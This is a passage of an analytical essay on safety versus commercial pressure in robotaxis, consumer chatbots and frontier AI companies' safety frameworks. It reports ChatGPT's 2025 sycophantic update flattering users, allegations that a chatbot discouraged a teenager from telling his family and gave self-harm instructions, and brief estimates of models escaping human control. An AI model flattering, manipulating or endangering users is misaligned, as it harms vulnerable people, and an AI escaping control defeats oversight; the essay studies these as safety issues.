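Cruise told journalists about the first part of the crash but left out the dragging, and it also failed to explain the dragging to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video it saw in its first meeting with the company ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, had trouble with their internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the road safety regulator, NHTSA.

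The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The company withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise more than the fines, which were trivial for a company of its size.

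Cruise had not caused the original collision, and the company might have saved its business by giving a full account on the first day. Nobody outside the company can say whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. But its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives no crash rate for Cruise, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven.

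### Tesla: a verdict and a race for miles

Tesla started from a different product, Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

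Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the system. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerned a system that a human supervises, so it provides little evidence of how safely Tesla's robotaxis drive. But it suggests that a company can pay heavily for overstating its technology's capabilities.

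Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and later removed the employee from some cars. In July 2026, the company's AI chief told investors on an earnings call that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so Tesla's record does not prove that its cars are safer than human drivers.

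A crash count can also easily make a driverless car seem more dangerous than it is. Loynds (2026) notes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals in normal service, had eight crashes in its first two months. But four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Eight crashes also mean little without the number of miles driven.

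Meanwhile, the companies compete on miles driven. In October 2026, Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla drove more miles in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. In December, Tesla announced that it had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included miles with a human supervisor. If it did, it would be much weaker evidence about the software.

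### Waymo: good streets, bad freeways

Waymo has published by far the most evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, very close to the distance in the RAND calculation. The company still does not claim a lower death rate, because it has driven too few miles in the places where it operates for a statistical test. A fleet's count of fatal crashes also includes those caused by other drivers. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car.

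The results for injuries are much clearer. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The larger numbers are rounded.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
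| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The figures suggest that, at least for Waymo, pedestrians have gained more than most other groups, contrary to Koopman's fear that robotaxis would protect passengers at the expense of people on foot.

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the reports it must file with NHTSA, with human drivers' crashes in police records. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. It also combines many versions of the software, which could make an improvement or a new fault in the latest version hard to see.

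The IIHS study is valuable because Waymo also has an interest in the result. Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and judged for themselves which crashes a person would have reported. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Two analyses using different methods have now found that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, at least on city streets.

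Neither result establishes how the cars perform on freeways. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, yet it began offering freeway rides to the public in 2025. It paused those rides in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The recall report described more than a dozen incidents of cars entering closed construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

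On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It then issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

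The freeway ban looks reasonable, even for a company with an excellent average safety record. The DMV knew of a specific fault that endangered road workers and had returned after Waymo's first attempt to fix it. Waymo could also keep operating and learning on ordinary streets. A supporter of early launch could object that the ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, but nobody has the freeway data to show that they are.

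### What does come first

While California's ban was in force, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, "in alignment with our safety-first principles", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). No regulator had ordered Waymo to give up that business, so it backed its statement with action. But it did so only after the ban, and it had already resumed freeway driving once before solving the problem.

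Koopman thinks companies should stop using language like "safety first". No chief executive will bankrupt a company to make its cars a little safer, and few passengers would pay $1,000 for a ride slightly safer than one costing $20. In practice, a company's survival comes before its safety goals. Legal requirements ought to come before both, but a company may expect a recall to come only after its next round of funding. When a company that promised "safety first" has an embarrassing crash, the public concludes that the promise was never sincere.

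Koopman proposes that companies make promises they can keep. They should agree on minimum requirements with everyone their cars affect, including passengers, other road users and cities, and meet them whatever the cost. They should also publish how well they are doing on each one. He does not trust companies to do this on their own, so he wants internal controls backed by government oversight.

Koopman's proposal, like the milder alternative to Vision Zero, sets a fixed minimum and allows trade-offs above it, but it puts more emphasis on honesty. The minimum is hard to agree on because a fire department, a cyclist and a passenger will want different things, and Koopman leaves the exact level to public debate. Honest reporting is easier to demand now. Regulators could require every company to publish its driverless miles as well as its crashes, which would let outsiders check most of the claims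 that Tesla and Cruise made about their cars.

### Who sets the level

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make the roads safer overall. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, the kind of conduct that ruined Cruise. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

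American regulators have mostly set the required level of safety after something goes wrong. NHTSA collects crash reports and oversees recalls for defects that create an unreasonable risk, but Koopman noted in 2022 that federal policy described its approach as "nonregulatory". States can require more through their permits. Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This demanding requirement came a year after the company started carrying passengers there.

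The British standard is also stricter than the average-driver benchmark that RAND and Waymo use, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. If it were half the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%, and Waymo would still comfortably meet the standard. A car only 10% safer than the average driver, which RAND's model would allow onto the road, would have almost twice the crash rate of a careful driver.

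## Consumer chatbots: when users prefer the riskier version

Robotaxi passengers want a safe car, so making the car safer also makes it easier to sell. But many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with whatever they type to one that disagrees, even though the agreeable one can seriously harm some of them. If a company judges its chatbot by what users like and how often they return, it will reward the harmful behaviour even if nobody there decides to save money on safety.

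OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honesty.

### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI trains an existing model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company's systems score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

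Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Without being told to flatter, the model starts to learn flattery once the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

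OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signals had weakened the main one, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may have contributed, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests and has experienced staff try out the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old one. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and users liked it, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favourable test results and a few people's impressions. It relied on the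 test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns" among the things it compares.

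The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but in that case the company knew more than its account suggests.

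Neither account shows that anyone at OpenAI knowingly traded users' health for growth. The company's mistake resembles that of Ford's recall office, which followed a routine that gave no weight to what it did not measure. But OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users who had not taken part in the test complained almost at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

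Public ridicule led OpenAI to correct the product within days, far faster than a court could have forced it to. But ridicule worked only on a version absurd enough to mock. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also among those Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. In August, it replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less flattering GPT-5.

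OpenAI also had some evidence that frequent use is an unreliable sign of success. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may use it more. Either way, a rising return rate may come partly from people who are doing badly.

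### A small share of 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny percentages meant many people.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
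| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures count people in distress and do not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. If 800,000 of 800 million users (0.1%) showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that found 80% of them would flag 640,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of the other users, it would add about 560,000. The company would then count 1.2 million people, nearly half of them by mistake.

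Even a much lower figure could mean harm to many people. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people, 1,200 people would receive one every week.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and eventually gave him practical instructions. He died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

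Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o. The parents' lawyers allege that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, so he moved OpenAI's launch to 13 May and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. They also allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. The lawyers rely partly on press reports and on remarks by employees, one of whom complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

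They also argue that OpenAI did the wrong kind of testing. They infer from a later company document that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. The model scored 100% on those for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several exchanges. OpenAI builds its newer tests from deliberately difficult cases, so harder questions may explain some of the drop.

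A design that keeps people talking raises the risk of an unsafe answer even if no single answer becomes more dangerous, because each answer is another chance for something to go wrong. If a model answers safely 99.5% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is about 10% over 20 answers and 63% over 200. This assumes that the safeguards work equally well throughout, but OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

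The complaint's main evidence about motive is a series of rule changes. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o launch, the company issued new rules that the model should offer crisis resources but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered the topic in a section about taking extra care. The lawyers allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged.

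The documents the lawyers quote also allow a more charitable reading. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every mention of it, and the 2025 rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI may have thought that a person who confides a suicidal thought needs more than a refusal. The lawyers make a stronger argument when they point out that ChatGPT flatly refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse.

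They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. But they also say the same technology rated the photograph he uploaded on his last night at 0% risk of self-harm. The detector was evidently less capable than they claim elsewhere in the complaint. This helps OpenAI on the question of what it knew, but hurts it on whether the product was safe.

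According to TIME (2025), the family changed its claim in October 2025 from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. To succeed, the lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, much as Lilly Gray's family and Richard Grimshaw had to prove against Ford.

OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it extended its deepest sympathies to the family and was reviewing the filing. It has since argued in court that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

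In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, and it was still undecided whether the chatbot counted as a product or a service. A federal judge had also refused to halt a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

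Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and they point to sycophancy as a way of building dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). This answer is convenient for OpenAI, but it has some merit, because if only one company makes its chatbot less agreeable, users who want flattery can go to another.

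### Character.AI

Character.AI sold companionship more directly, through an app that lets people talk to invented characters that imitate human behaviour. The app became popular with teenagers. A mother sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide less than a year after he began using it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that the app counts as a product where the harm comes from its design rather than from ideas or expressions in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. OpenAI now has to persuade another court that ChatGPT should be treated differently.

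In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It had settled litigation by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Investors had once valued the business at over $1 billion.

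The lawsuits and the loss of teenage users may both have contributed to the company's bankruptcy, but the order of events does not prove that either did. Larger companies' chatbots may also have taken its customers, or the app may have cost more to run than users would pay. All of these explanations are guesses. The bankruptcy does show how little money may be left for anyone with a claim against such a company, which is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described.

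### What users lose

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company responded to the complaints by letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and warned that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Code Orange is stronger evidence of a conflict between safety and growth than the April release, because OpenAI knew by then what excessive agreeableness could do.

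The users who protested still had a point, because most people who enjoy a warm chatbot probably come to no harm, and removing it to protect a small minority deprives the rest of something they enjoy. OpenAI's staff had argued about this in 2020, when people were falling in love with chatbots on Replika, an app that used the company's technology. Some employees thought the app was too risky, and others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

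Strict safeguards can also fail the people they are meant to protect. The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). This might have saved their son. But in the earlier example, a company that ended every flagged conversation would cut off 560,000 people a week by mistake, along with 640,000 people in real distress, some of whom may have nobody else to talk to.

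But safer answers need not be colder or less useful. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up gradually, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. A safeguard that makes people use ChatGPT less is a harder test of OpenAI's priorities, because the company can adopt one like safety summaries without losing users.

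### Before and after the lawsuits

The Raine case makes a useful dividing line, although families had already sued Character.AI by then.

| Date | Change | Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI promises tests for sycophancy and says that behaviour problems can block a launch | Before |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Before |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces a 120-day plan to protect teenagers and people in crisis | After |
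| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard release tests | After |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors | After |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's planned date for age checks | After |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls | After |

Before the suit, OpenAI changed how the model behaved towards all users, and the first of these changes followed public ridicule. Most of the measures for children came after the suit. The Raines had asked for age verification and parental controls, and OpenAI published its plan a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

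A week is too short to design such features, so OpenAI had probably begun some of the work already. Its head of safety systems had told colleagues in June about efforts to protect vulnerable users. But ChatGPT had been on the market for almost three years by then, and parental controls were not a new idea, so the lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster.

The newer safeguards may not be enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced most of these changes. His father alleges that when Mathias wrote about killing himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect the case to join the others in San Francisco.

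## Frontier AI companies: safety promises that depend on rivals

When eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October 2026, the company said it wanted rules for the whole industry. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, also call for industry-wide rules on far larger dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Many have published promises about the precautions they will take. By October 2025, at least six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had worded those promises so that they could depend on what other companies did.

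### A promise to pause, and how it ended

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and which safeguards each ability requires. For example, if a model could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must block requests for that help and protect the model from theft. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model (Anthropic, 2023).

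Anthropic grouped its safeguards into levels and promised to pause if it could not put the next level in place before a model required it. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This looked like a minimum that no commercial benefit could override.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would add little to the total risk. It would then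 admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with some successes, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company also switched on its third level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. The thresholds were less effective at persuading others. Anthropic's models soon passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

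Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause. General Motors had a similar incentive to keep the word "defect" out of its reports.

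The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will keep its existing safeguards at least as strong, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and work towards publicly listed safety goals, though it says these goals are not "hard commitments". Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. One is that a developer whose model can automate AI research should have a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a team backed by a powerful government tries to steal it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

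### Why pausing alone might not help

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused also falls behind and loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

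Suppose three companies together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, with 2 percentage points coming from a careful company and 4 from each of two careless ones. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear. But its customers, staff and investors may move to the other two, which would then grow faster and lose a source of safety research. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it adds more than 2 points to the risk from the other companies.

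Anthropic does not estimate that number in its policy, and the number could be negative. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If competitors partly follow Anthropic's lead, a pause would slow them too.

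The argument is sound within limits, but every developer can use it. Each of the three companies can say that its pause would only help the other two, so none pauses, even if all three would rather pause together. This is a safety race, which researchers have studied with mathematical models and experiments.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three scenarios involving competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic would call a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

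| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
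| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. The first promise requires a clear lead, which may be uncommon, because Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires evidence about all competitors, so it does not apply if even one of them is careless.

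Anthropic can still pause in that case, and it added a sentence to its policy in April to make this clear (Anthropic, 2026). If it goes ahead and its argument for doing so relies heavily on its models adding little to the danger from other developers, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation. The board and an independent trust must then also approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

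The biggest change is in Anthropic's default when little is known about its competitors. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic needed a reason to relax, while the new one starts from weaker promises and applies the stricter ones only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, so that evidence will often be missing, and Anthropic will then be free to proceed.

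Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably, because they think a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave in place a promise it would probably break. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The honesty is a real gain, but outsiders can no longer rely on the simple test of whether Anthropic has paused. They must instead judge a long argument about risk, which takes expertise and information that Anthropic may have removed. The policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust asks for one.

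### OpenAI's clause and the others

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, the risk a product adds compared with a baseline. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

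That last condition is useful because, if every company followed it, none could let its safety standards fall below those of the least careful one. But they could all lower their standards to just above that level, which is where Kay thought a company concerned for its reputation would settle anyway.

A study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, compared the frameworks and found that other companies are vaguer (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still said it might adjust its security levels if public models with similar abilities had weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond the tools people already have, including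 models anyone can download. Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and tools such as internet search.

Under Meta's wording, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that once two companies have models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model reaches the threshold, because neither is essential. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the rule in practice.

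### Three steps to matching a rival

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, on the principle that a new system must be at least as safe. That principle sets a minimum, whereas some AI companies use a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline or aircraft maker persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more people.

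They break the companies' reasoning into three steps. A company must establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. The second step is harder, because a competitor may hide some safeguards for security reasons, and different methods can give equal protection. A company under pressure to launch also has a reason to overrate a competitor's abilities and underrate its precautions, since both errors would favor weaker safeguards.

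The third step depends on the kind of harm. The argument works best for a terrorist group that needs one capable model and can already get one elsewhere. Even then, the group must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths.

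The argument that a company can relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a competitor's chatbot has 100 million users and weak safeguards, and seriously harms 10 in every million users each year, or 1,000 people. Another company has 300 million users and better safeguards, and harms 2 in every million, or 600 people. If the second company copied the first, it would harm 3,000 people, and the total would rise from 1,600 to 4,000. All the added harm would fall on the second company's users, who were not exposed to the competitor's weak safeguards because they used a different product.

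OpenAI's clause applies only to the categories of severe harm that its framework tracks. These do not include harm to users' mental health, but they do include cybersecurity, where the number of users may also matter. A skilled attacker will look for the least protected model, but many petty criminals will probably use whichever chatbot they already have.

The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. If six companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 6%. Escaped models might also help one another, which would increase the total risk.

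Small steps can do damage even when a company judges each one correctly. If six companies in turn make a change that raises the total risk by 10%, the risk ends up 77% higher, though each could fairly call its own change small. Williams and colleagues add that if a company recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, it can hardly tell a court that it did not foresee the harm. The jury in the Pinto case punished Ford for much the same behaviour, knowing about a danger and failing to act.

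### Broken promises, alleged and admitted

Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to their frameworks. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted several lapses, including finishing one set of tests three days late and omitting basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities from some tests. It thought the lapses posed minimal danger, and it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not call for that protection. It may be right in both cases, but a company that can rewrite its rules shortly before they apply is not tightly bound by them.

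Outside groups have made more serious accusations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. In 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

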